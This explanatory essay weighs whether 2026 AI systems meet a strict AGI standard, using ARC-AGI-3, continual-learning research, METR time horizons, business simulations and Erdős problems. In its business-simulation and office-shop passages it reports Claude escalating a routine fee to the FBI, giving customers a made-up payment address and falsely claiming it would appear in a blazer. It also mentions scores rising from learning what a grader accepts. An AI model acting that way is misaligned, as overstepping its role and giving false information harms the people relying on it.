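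Which score to use depends on the question. Hassabis's definition concerns what a system can do, so 99.9% is the better measure of whether Astra, with its normal memory features, can master these games. Comparing models requires matching conditions. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only the second figure came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, still a very large improvement in about two months.

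### Acquired ability or a narrow test

The simplest explanation for this improvement is that the models gained the ability they had lacked. Through the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Since the baseline excludes people who failed to complete a level, Astra beat well over half of the people tested on most levels. The games were private, so it could not simply have memorised published solutions.

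Astra's play also supports this explanation. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote each game's rules in its own compact shorthand, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make in what order. Opus 4.7 had failed at this step in cd82, where it knew what the keys did but never turned that knowledge into a plan. The foundation had expected even systems that could finish the games to need far more exploration than people, but the leading models did not.

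A less flattering explanation is that developers trained their models for games of this kind. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so it could have used similar puzzles in training, though there is no direct evidence that it did. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports results from Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought the results were consistent with training on a particular genre.

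Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that one poor result could be an isolated setback. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite doing far worse overall. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, though by much less than on ARC-AGI-3. They disagree mainly about how broad the gain was. One would expect smaller gains on a different set of games if the models had both improved in general and benefited from practice on the better-known format.

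Better harnesses, rather than better models, may also explain part of the rise. The Next Web reports that a harness from Nvidia took Opus 5 from a score of 30.2% to completing every level. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims 99.95% with the same model. Both results need caution because a harness can contain help designed for the games, and Strands reported its own figure. If the results hold up on the private games, Opus 5 already had much of the necessary ability in July but did not show it with the standard harness.

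Chollet's own argument shows why the scores cannot settle the matter. He wanted to account for practice and prior knowledge, but the formula counts only the actions taken within a game. A model trained on a million similar games would get the same score as one that had never seen anything like them if both used the same number of actions. People also bring experience, often including years of video games, but nobody has played a million games made to resemble ARC-AGI-3. A model might have, and AI companies don't publish enough about their training for outsiders to rule it out.

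The models probably made a real but limited gain. Astra can now work out the rules of an unfamiliar small game in fewer moves than most people. That is a substantial ability even if Astra practiced on similar games, just as a chess player's skill at new positions is real even though it came from training. In March 2026, a critic could have used ARC-AGI-3 alone to show that no leading model met the strict standard. That argument no longer works against Astra when it uses its memory features. The March scores were also a poor guide to how long the weakness would last.

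Success on these games shows much less about the rest of the standard. ARC Prize acknowledges that they are deterministic, closed-ended and less complex than the real world. A designer chose each game's goal, so the player has to find it but never has to decide what is worth pursuing. A system can also learn one game without any lasting change to the model that plays the next.

ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress but says "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It had already warned when it launched the benchmark that a top score would not prove AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop also wrote that the evidence for calling Astra AGI was still lacking. The foundation is now considering how to test open-ended innovation, which would come closer to the abilities that Hassabis puts first.

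## Learning after training has ended

GPT-6 Astra can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, but it begins the next game with the same weights. A person who has played twenty such games usually applies something learned from them to the next one. Continual learning means gaining lasting knowledge and skill from experience after release without losing what was learned before. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that learning is "synonymous with intelligence" and that the technique for changing a model over time "has not been cracked yet".

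Companies have reasons to keep released weights fixed. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article in the newsletter Transformer, explains that malicious users could easily teach a model to give racist answers if every conversation changed it. Gabe Goodhart of IBM, quoted in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, says people trust a system because it works the same way today as it did yesterday. Fixed weights therefore don't prove that a model couldn't learn. But companies also face a technical obstacle, because further training tends to damage what a model has already learned.

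### One correction, four designs

Suppose an accountant tells her AI assistant on Monday that the company's financial year starts in April, not January. When she asks for first-quarter sales on Friday, the assistant should give her the figures for April to June.

If the assistant has only its context window, it will get this right as long as she asks in the same conversation and Monday's message still fits in the window. In a new conversation it will probably use January to March.

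In a design with stored notes, the model writes a line in a file on Monday, and the harness puts that file into every later conversation. The accountant can read the file and correct it. How well this works depends on what the model wrote. "The financial year starts in April" will help with Friday's question and many others, while "the user wants April to June" will mislead the assistant when she asks about the second quarter. The file also grows, so eventually the system has to leave things out.

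A retrieval system keeps a larger record in a database. On Friday the harness searches it for passages related to the request and copies the best matches into the context window. Because "first-quarter sales" and "the financial year starts in April" have few words in common, the search may miss the right passage, and nothing in the window would show the model that it is missing.

The remaining design updates the weights until the model answers "April to June" without a reminder. The correction no longer has to fit in the context window, but the change is hard to inspect or undo, and the assistant may overgeneralize and assume every company's financial year starts in April. If all customers share the weights, one accountant's correction affects everybody. Developers can limit this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.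 Transformer compares LoRA to a sticky note in a cookbook, which is fine for a small change but would not turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

For a single fact like this one, good notes are probably the best of the four. The argument for changing the weights depends on harder kinds of learning.

### Why new training damages old skills

Researchers have known since 1989 that training a neural network on a new task can erase what it learned from an earlier one, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. It happens because the same weights serve many abilities. A toy model is enough to demonstrate it.

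The model takes two numbers, *x* and *y*, and returns *ax* + *by*, where *a* and *b* are its weights. With both weights at 1, it correctly answers 2 when *x* and *y* are both 1. Now it must also learn to answer 3 when *x* is 1 and *y* is 0.

| Training | *a* | *b* | Old task (should be 2) | New task (should be 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| New example only | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
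| New and old examples together | 3 | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| New example, with a penalty for changing weights | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| New example, only changes that keep the old answer | 3 | −1 | 2 | 3 |

Training on the new example alone raises *a* to 3 and makes the old answer wrong. The model could do both tasks with *a* = 3 and *b* = −1, but this training does not move *b* towards −1.

The other rows correspond to real methods. Replay mixes old examples with the new ones. Elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Both weights mattered equally here, so the penalty produces a compromise that gets both tasks wrong. In a large network, many weights matter little to any one old skill, so the compromise usually does less harm. The last row restricts training to changes that don't disturb old answers, here by raising *a*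 and lowering *b* by the same amount. Developers can also freeze the old weights and add new ones, as LoRA does. *DYNA* (2026) describes a system that avoids the problem by storing new facts outside the model.

Forgetting also occurs in large language models. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes experiments on models with 1 to 7 billion weights. Further training on instructions eroded the models' knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension, and the larger models lost more. However, some of the loss may be superficial. Another group found that models sometimes kept the knowledge but stopped applying it properly, and that freezing the bottom layers largely prevented this.

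The most encouraging result in the survey comes from replay, which mixes a small amount of the old text into the new training. Models with up to 10 billion weights absorbed large new collections of text with almost no loss, as long as training used replay and temporarily made larger adjustments to the weights. This helps a developer who wants to update a model every few months, but it helps the accountant much less, since the accountant supplied only one sentence.

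Reinforcement learning may also cause less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and training strengthens those that score well. Ordinary fine-tuning makes the model imitate answers from elsewhere, which can pull it far from its earlier behaviour. Hou and colleagues report that learning from its own answers has a notable advantage, but *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) disputes this.

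Some newer designs let part of a model keep changing while people use it. Google's Titans runs a small memory network beside a frozen main model and updates the memory network whenever the input is surprising. Its successor, Hope, has parts that update at different speeds. According to IBM, Google reported that Hope did better than a standard model at predicting text and answering common-sense questions, and that both designs beat some rivals at finding details in long documents. These tests are weak evidence of whether a system would get better at a job after a month of doing it. Goodhart did not think the results solved the problem of forgetting.

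*An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026) describes a more direct experiment, which appeared in November 2026. A team led by Jiajun Fan gave a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights and to its marked answers. The model found an internal pattern that separated its finished answers from those that ran out of space, and weakened that pattern. Accuracy on 490 new problems rose by 6.6 percentage points, or about 32 more correct answers. The model did improve itself, but the edit seems to have helped it finish its answers rather than taught it any mathematics.

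As of late 2026, no leading assistant appears to update its own weights while in use. An October article in Tom's Guide, *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, still lists this among the things current models don't do automatically. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark paper from the same month, describes two widely used agent products, Claude Cowork and Codex, as relying on stored memories and skills with preset rules for handling them. The nearest commercial equivalent is retraining in batches. Datawizz (2026) sells a service that turns customers' corrections into training data and tests each update before release, but the company says the process is "not always-on".

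### Measuring improvement over a series of tasks

A good score late in a series of tasks doesn't show that a system has learned anything, because it might have scored just as well at the start. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore ran each system in two ways, once with its experience of earlier tasks and once starting afresh every time. They calculated

gain = (*R*with − *R*without) / (*R*max − *R*without),

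where *R* is the average reward and *R*max is the highest reward possible.

In one of the six fields, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscurely named tables. It can look things up 15 times per question, and its reward is the share of those look-ups it doesn't use. Suppose an agent without memory needs 12 look-ups on average, for a reward of 0.2, and one with memory needs six, for a reward of 0.6. If the maximum reward is 1, memory provides 0.4 of a possible 0.8 improvement, a gain of 50%. Halfway through, the table names change, so the agent also has to notice that some of its knowledge is out of date.

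The best of the 12 systems had a gain of 25.4%. For three of the models, the results allow a comparison between designs much like those in the accountant's example:

| Model | Whole history in context | Notes the model writes | Retrieval (Mem0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% | 20.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% | – |

Asawa and colleagues' results show that current models are often poor at deciding what to write down. The results don't fully support their stronger conclusion, that keeping the history works better than dedicated memory systems. Notes were clearly worse for GPT-5.4, but retrieval matched the full history, and Gemini did slightly better with notes, though the difference is within the margin of error.

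The systems also failed in ways that better storage would not fix. They often kept a wrong early belief after feedback contradicted it, and they gave too much weight to recent tasks. Even the top-ranked system gained very little from experience in poker, work on a codebase and studies of disease.

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found larger improvements in *ContinualSkillBench*, which gave three models 100 tasks in each of five fields, with feedback after every task. Experience helped in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and field. In a closer comparison covering two of the models and three fields, agents scored about 0.47 on average with no memory and 0.58 when they kept their history. Agents that also maintained a library of written skills averaged 0.58 as well.

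Some of this improvement may be shallow. GPT-5.3-Codex's score on short-answer healthcare questions rose from 32% to 86%, which looks more like learning what form of answer the grader accepts than learning medicine. Guan and colleagues raise the same concern about adapting to output conventions. They also found that GPT-4o, the weakest model, collected more skills than the others but reused them less.

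*Continual Learning Exam*, the largest of these benchmarks, is the least informative about learning itself. It contains 120 professional jobs, each with five connected assignments, and an agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. In one job, an engineer lists the bug fixes for a computer chip in the first assignment and needs that list again later. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code harness, completed 47.7% of the assignments and 23.3% of the jobs, with one chance to revise each failed attempt.

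A system with a steady 75% chance of passing each assignment would finish about 24% of the jobs (0.75⁵), so the second figure is not clear evidence of a failure to build on experience. The exam's developers acknowledge that isolating learning across jobs would require a matching run that wipes the agent's memory before each one. Marking errors may also have lowered the scores. An assignment has 27 checklist items on average, and the agent must satisfy all of them. The automatic marker agreed with people on 96.9% of items. If its mistakes were spread evenly, it would mark every item correctly on only about 42% of assignments. Mistakes probably cluster, so the true effect should be smaller.

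None of the three benchmarks includes human scores in its main results. Domain experts judged the tasks of Asawa and colleagues to be learnable, but a gain of 25.4% doesn't show whether a new employee would have gained 30% or 90%. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) lists several similar benchmarks, on subjects from software repair to forecasting world events. For judging AI by the strict standard, a human comparison on any of these benchmarks would be more useful than another list of model scores.

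### Whether context can stand in for memory

*A Definition of AGI* calls relying on long context windows a "contortion", its term for using a strength in one ability to cover up a weakness in another. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that long contexts take a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and fail when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated information. In their view, retrieval can look up facts but can't replace a memory that grows with experience. They suggest a possible remedy, an adapter that continually adjusts the model's weights.

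Transformer reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed. In a March 2026 paper, Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik argued that AI needs an entirely new design. According to *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* in The Indian Express, they want a controller that switches between learning by watching and learning by acting, as a toddler does.

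Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, takes the opposite view. He expects that developers who keep scaling up current systems will get something "indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free". Some evidence supports him. GPT-3 showed in 2020 that a model can pick up a task from examples in its window, and some windows now hold one to two million tokens (the word fragments a model reads). Astra learned unfamiliar games with frozen weights, and frozen models can improve over a series of tasks on the benchmarks above.

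Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems", and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Anthropic has a stake in the answer, and no public system has yet fulfilled Douglas's prediction. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says models could transform the world without continual learning. He may be right, but transforming the world would not show that they meet the strict standard.

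A context window of two million tokens could hold roughly 15 working weeks of what an office worker reads and hears, assuming 20,000 words a day and about four tokens for every three words. On capacity alone, Hendrycks and his co-authors are therefore too pessimistic about tasks that take weeks. But a career would not fit, and a model that gives too much weight to recent events won't make full use of what does fit.

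Hassabis's position is less clear than his remark about changing the model suggests. Under his definition, an assistant that used notes to learn everything a person would from the same experience should still pass. At Davos he also asked for context windows that store only the important things. The forum post *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI* notes that he sometimes seems to use "long-term memory" and "continual learning" interchangeably.

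Calling notes a contortion is therefore a strong objection only if people can learn something that a model with notes can't. The most likely examples are skills that are hard to put into words. The accountant's rule fits in a sentence, but an experienced radiologist could not write down everything that helps her spot a tumour, and a trainee who memorised her notes would still need years of practice. Examples in a context window can teach a model some things that instructions can't, but nobody has shown that they can replace years of practice.

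A fair test would give two versions of the same model several months of experience in a job like this. One would keep its weights fixed and use context, notes and retrieval, while the other would also update its weights. People new to the job would do the same work, and researchers would check regularly that neither version had lost older skills. If the frozen version kept pace with the people long after its history had outgrown its context window, Lambert would be right and Hassabis's missing technique would be unnecessary. If it levelled off while the other version and the people continued to improve, that would support Hendrycks and his co-authors. Existing benchmarks are far from such a test. The sequences in *Continual Learning Bench* are only tens of tasks long, and none of the systems in it updated its weights.

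## Planning and working over long periods

Hassabis's example of long-term planning is a student who takes a four-year degree to get a better job in ten years. This requires several abilities. The student has to keep her goal through years in which other things look more tempting, and change her plan if she fails chemistry or if the industry she was aiming for shrinks. She also has to remember to do things at the right moment, such as applying for an internship in the autumn. Burnell and colleagues call this last ability prospective memory and list it separately from planning, which they define as forming sequences of actions to reach a goal. They also treat setting and maintaining the goal as a separate ability.

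The student gets exam marks within months, but she may not know for ten years whether the degree was a good choice, and she gets only one attempt. A chess program can play a million games to find out which early moves lead to wins, but she has to rely on other people's experience and her understanding of how the world works.

Hassabis told Kantrowitz that current systems can make only short-term plans, and that longer ones probably need a world model, which represents how things behave and what causes what. He sees video generators as a step towards one. But predicting how water pours is very different from predicting a job market, and language models have already been trained on far more career advice than any student has read. Hassabis also said that people make such plans "quite effortlessly", which overstates their ability, since many students drop out or end up in unrelated jobs.

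### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measurements of AI performance on long tasks come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, though its tasks take much less time than a university degree. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced METR's method and defined a system's 50% time horizon as how long people typically take to do tasks that the system completes half the time.

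METR first pays skilled people to do the tasks as quickly as they can. These people work in software, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years' experience on average. For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so times of two and eight hours give four hours. The AI system then attempts each task six times, using a harness with tools, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

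METR then fits an S-shaped logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from task length, measured by how long the task takes a human. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that the curve uses the logarithm of this length, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from eight to 16. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it predicts an 80% chance.

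METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures how hard a task is for people. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people do. It also distinguishes a thousand-hour task from a thousand separate one-hour problems, which a thousand people could divide among themselves. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

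On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% success rate that defines its horizon was therefore partly an average over tasks it could do reliably and tasks it couldn't do at all, rather than an even chance on every task.

### The latest figures and their limits

In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated 50% horizons of about 3.6 hours for GPT-5 and 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. In February, it estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. In May, it estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on its set of tasks.

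The warning reflects a shortage of long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the set take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those; the rest have estimated times. Fitting the curve also requires some tasks that the system fails, and few of those remained for the best systems. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) notes that METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from about five to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally.

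The growth rate is also uncertain. Using its original tasks, METR estimated a doubling time of about seven months from 2019 to 2025. For models since 2024, the estimate was 109 days with the original tasks and 89 days with the larger set, so changing the tasks made progress look faster.

METR published a new round of measurements in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes them as covering abilities relevant to AI research. The new round added tasks that were far longer than the old ones and others that were more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The figures above and the calculation below use the earlier measurements.

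### A curve worked through

For Claude Mythos Preview, take METR's lower bound of 16 hours as the 50% horizon and 3.1 hours as the 80% horizon. The logistic curve is easiest to use in the form of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

*odds*(*t*) = (16 / *t*)^*k*,

where *t* is the task length in hours and *k* says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At 16 hours the odds are 1, which is a 50% chance, as required.

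The 80% horizon determines *k*. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so (16 / 3.1)^*k* = 4. Since 16 / 3.1 is about 5.16, *k* is log 4 / log 5.16, or about 0.845.

For a 160-hour task, about a month of full-time work, the odds are (16 / 160)^0.845, or about 0.143. That is a probability of 0.143 / 1.143, or about 12%.

This result illustrates the formula and is not a forecast, because it extends the curve to tasks ten times longer than the reliable limit. Small changes in the inputs also affect it. One published reading of METR's chart puts the 80% horizon at four hours, which would lower the result to 9%. If the 50% horizon were 32 hours and the 80% horizon were still 3.1 hours, the result would be 28%.

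The answer changes much more if we assume that the 160-hour task consists of ten 16-hour stages, each with an independent 50% chance of success, and that one failure ruins the whole task. The chance of finishing is then 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. A system that notices and repairs its mistakes would do better. Measurements at 16 hours cannot show which assumption is closer to the truth at 160. The formula would even give a 0.7% chance of completing a degree that took 6,000 hours, but that number is meaningless because METR has never tested anything like a degree.

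The curve has problems within the tested range as well. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, the relationship was close to METR's assumption, which is mildly reassuring about horizons between 3.1 and 16 hours.

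### Tidy tasks and real research work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and can be scored automatically. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways the tasks differ from real work: they involve no other agents to cooperate or compete with, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes. Witkin concludes that the results are almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. That goes too far, because a system that can debug complex software for hours has a skill that employers pay for. But his objection is a good reason not to assume that a system with a 16-hour horizon can be trusted with any two-day job.

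Data from inside AI companies support this caution. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete real research tasks on their own. From March to October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. By comparison, the curve for Mythos Preview puts its success rate at 76–85% on METR tasks of two to four hours.

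The kind of work affected success even more than its length did. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the software that serves its models to users.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates from OpenAI's data that its agents' 80% horizon, the length of task they can complete 80% of the time, is about 16 minutes. This figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. For Google's internal tasks, he gets about nine minutes. He argues that charts like METR's badly mislead people about real work, and that the gap between the charts and real work is widening.

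A rough calculation from OpenAI's two October figures gives a similar result. If 46% applies to a task of 2.8 hours and 35% to one of 5.7 hours, a logistic curve through both points crosses 50% at 2.2 hours and 80% at about 16 minutes. The match is partly luck, because Naam's figure includes his upward adjustment and this one doesn't.

Part of the gap comes from whose working time is measured. METR's workers are new to each task, whereas OpenAI's estimates are for people in its own research teams. Naam mentions an estimate that a specialist may be up to ten times faster than METR's generally skilled workers. At that rate, 16 minutes for an insider would correspond to about 2.7 hours for a newcomer, close to the 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview. But OpenAI was probably using stronger models by October. Naam's projection for the newest models is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure, so even a tenfold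 correction would leave a threefold gap.

The two sets of results therefore contradict each other less than Naam's title suggests. METR's measurements can be accurate for tidy tasks and still greatly overstate how much ordinary research a company can delegate without supervision.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes another METR comparison, of what people and agents achieve as their budgets grow. The task was to speed up the training of a small language model. The best agents were better value than people only up to about $3,300, and some agents had no advantage at any budget. People seem to get more out of continued effort, although METR calls its estimate of the cost of human work very uncertain.

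### Businesses, freelance projects and office work

A simulated business comes closer to the student's situation, because early decisions affect what happens much later. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of the company Andon Labs gave each AI agent $500 and a simulated vending machine. The agent had to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and pay a $2 daily fee.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of about $2,218 in cash and inventory over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried, but it lost money in its worst run. Agents misread delivery dates, forgot orders and sometimes stopped running the business altogether. In one run, Claude treated the business as closed and reported the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. These breakdowns did not coincide with the context window filling up, so a shortage of memory probably doesn't fully explain them.

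Andon Labs later released a harder version that lasts a simulated year. Gemini 3 Pro finished with an average of about $5,478 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 with about $8,018 in February 2026. The company estimated that a good strategy could earn around $63,000, though this is a calculation rather than a human result in the simulation. The newer agents made progress by keeping the business going, but they were far from running it well.

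Anthropic also let Claude run a real shop in its office in 2025. Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* recounts that Claude sometimes gave customers a made-up address for sending money, and sold metal cubes at a loss because it hadn't checked what they cost. Claude also told one employee that it would be waiting by the shop in a navy blue blazer. This is only one case, and it involved an old model, but the mistakes resemble those in the simulation.

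AI agents did much worse on freelance work. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested them on 240 projects that freelancers had completed, including product design, animation, architecture and data analysis. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human reviewers compared each AI version with the freelancer's to judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on six projects (2.5%). Common faults were damaged files, missing parts and amateurish quality.

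GPT-5 scored only 1.7%. Its METR horizon is 3.6 hours, so if its success rate fell with task length as steeply as Mythos Preview's, it should have completed about a quarter of tasks of the median length. The difference shows how badly a horizon measured on software can predict success in other fields. METR says horizons may vary between fields by several orders of magnitude. These scores date from October 2025, before most of the models discussed above were released, so they are weak evidence about late 2026.

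AI systems have done far better on *GDPval* (2025), from Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI. Its 1,320 tasks, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan, come from 44 occupations and take a professional about seven hours on average. Experienced people in the same occupation compare an AI answer with a human one without knowing which is which. At launch, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4.

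The difference in length does not fully explain the large contrast with freelance work. Many *GDPval* tasks end in a document, spreadsheet or presentation, which language models are good at producing, while a freelance project may need a finished animation or a usable 3D model. *GDPval* also supplies a detailed brief and the necessary files. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the briefs and left out context, GPT-5 did worse because it had to work out more for itself.

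### Finishing a task and choosing a goal

A person can be good at finishing assignments and poor at deciding what to do with ten years. The studies above mostly measure the first ability:

| Measure | Length of the work | What the system must decide |
|---|---|---|
| METR's earlier tasks | Minutes to a few days of human work | How to reach a stated result |
| OpenAI's internal tasks | Up to eight hours in the figures above | How to do what a researcher asked |
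| *GDPval* | About seven hours on average | How to carry out a detailed brief |
| *Remote Labor Index* | Median 11.5 hours | How to satisfy a client's brief |
| *Vending-Bench*, second version | A simulated year | Which plan to follow and when to change it |

Only the vending business requires a system to revise its own plan over a long simulated period, and even there the goal of making money never changes. The student, by contrast, may find in her second year that she dislikes law and wants to be a teacher. She must then decide whether the original job is still worth pursuing, and no program can mark that decision as right or wrong. Real jobs pose the same problem on a smaller scale. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that workers often don't know at first what needs doing, that goals change along the way, and that people may disagree afterwards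 about whether the work was good.

METR's November update included some tasks that depend on this kind of judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing an evaluation includes deciding what is worth measuring, so the first result is relevant to choosing goals, though it concerns a single research project rather than a life plan.

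Nobody has run the test that Hassabis's example calls for, and the current models, only months old, are too new for it. His claim that systems cannot make ten-year plans is therefore an inference from shorter work. OpenAI's figures make the inference reasonable, because a system that fails more than half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks would fail many times in four years. But a system might fail at some steps and still complete the plan, as students can fail exams and still graduate if they notice what went wrong and act on it. A system's ability to recover from its own mistakes may matter more for long-term planning than the length of task it can finish without making one.

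## Invention and creativity

Deciding what is worth doing matters at least as much in research and art as in career planning. Hassabis's remarks at Davos imply a ranking of three achievements.

| Achievement | Hassabis's examples | How other people can judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Solving a stated problem | Predicting protein shapes; solving Erdős problems | Check the proof or repeat the experiment |
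| Posing a fruitful problem | A breakthrough conjecture | See whether it leads to further discoveries |
| Founding a theory or art form | General relativity; the work of Picasso and Mozart | See whether the theory explains more than older ones, or whether other artists take up the form |

He told Kantrowitz that solving any number of Erdős problems is still far from what Srinivasa Ramanujan could do. Ramanujan, a largely self-taught Indian mathematician, wrote down thousands of formulas that nobody had asked for, and other mathematicians spent decades proving them.

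The ladder is only a rough guide to difficulty. Mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, while a language model can write a hundred new conjectures in a few minutes. Most would be worthless, and the hard part of posing a problem is finding one worth solving.

### Erdős problems on a fixed budget

The mathematician Thomas Bloom's website lists 1,217 problems posed by Paul Erdős, of which 652 were still open in August 2026. AI systems had solved some by then, but many of those were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. Companies also announced successes without saying how often their systems had failed. In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026), but the model had found solutions that were already in the literature.

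*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, sets up a fairer test. Bloom chose 68 open conjectures he considered especially interesting and difficult. A human who settled any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. The AI system had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It had one attempt at each, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It had no internet access but could search 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

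A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets, and it solved five at least once. In the table, a network is a set of points with lines joining some of them, and colouring it means giving joined points different colours.

| Problem | What Astra showed | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
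|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets whose subsets all have different sums can be denser than Erdős believed | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | A network close enough to two-colourable never needs more than three colours | 6 of 6 | $47–271 |
| 126 | The sums of pairs from a large set always involve many different primes | 4 of 4 | $154–249 |
| 548 | A network with enough lines contains every tree of a given size | 1 of 3 | $363 |
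| 571 | For every fraction *α* from 1 up to 2, some forbidden pattern limits a network of *n* points to roughly *n*^*α* lines | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 works. So does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose 16 subsets have 16 different sums, and its largest member is smaller. Such sets can be compared by the ratio of their largest member to 2^*n*, where *n* is the number of members. The ratio is 8/16, or 0.5, for the first set and 7/16, or about 0.44, for the second. Erdős conjectured that it could never fall below some fixed positive number. Mathematicians had found sets with a ratio of about 0.22. Astra proved that the ratio can be made as close to zero as anyone likes by using large enough sets.

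This is a much greater achievement than an olympiad medal. Nobody had a proof, and Astra had to discover that the conjecture was false before disproving it. It is still problem solving, because Erdős had posed the question 95 years earlier.

Astra's successes were concentrated in a few problems. It solved problem 74 every time but failed all 172 completed attempts at 56 of the conjectures it never solved. Repeating the attempts would therefore probably not have solved many more. Reaching the five solutions cost over $220,000 in total, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run.

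The official score of 3% may understate Astra's mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean can take more work than finding it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives an extreme example. When an OpenAI model settled another famous Erdős problem, the ordinary proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result the proof relied on.

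By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), and OpenAI's release earlier that month accounted for many of them. A critic who relied on the 3% score in September would have had to revise the argument within two months.

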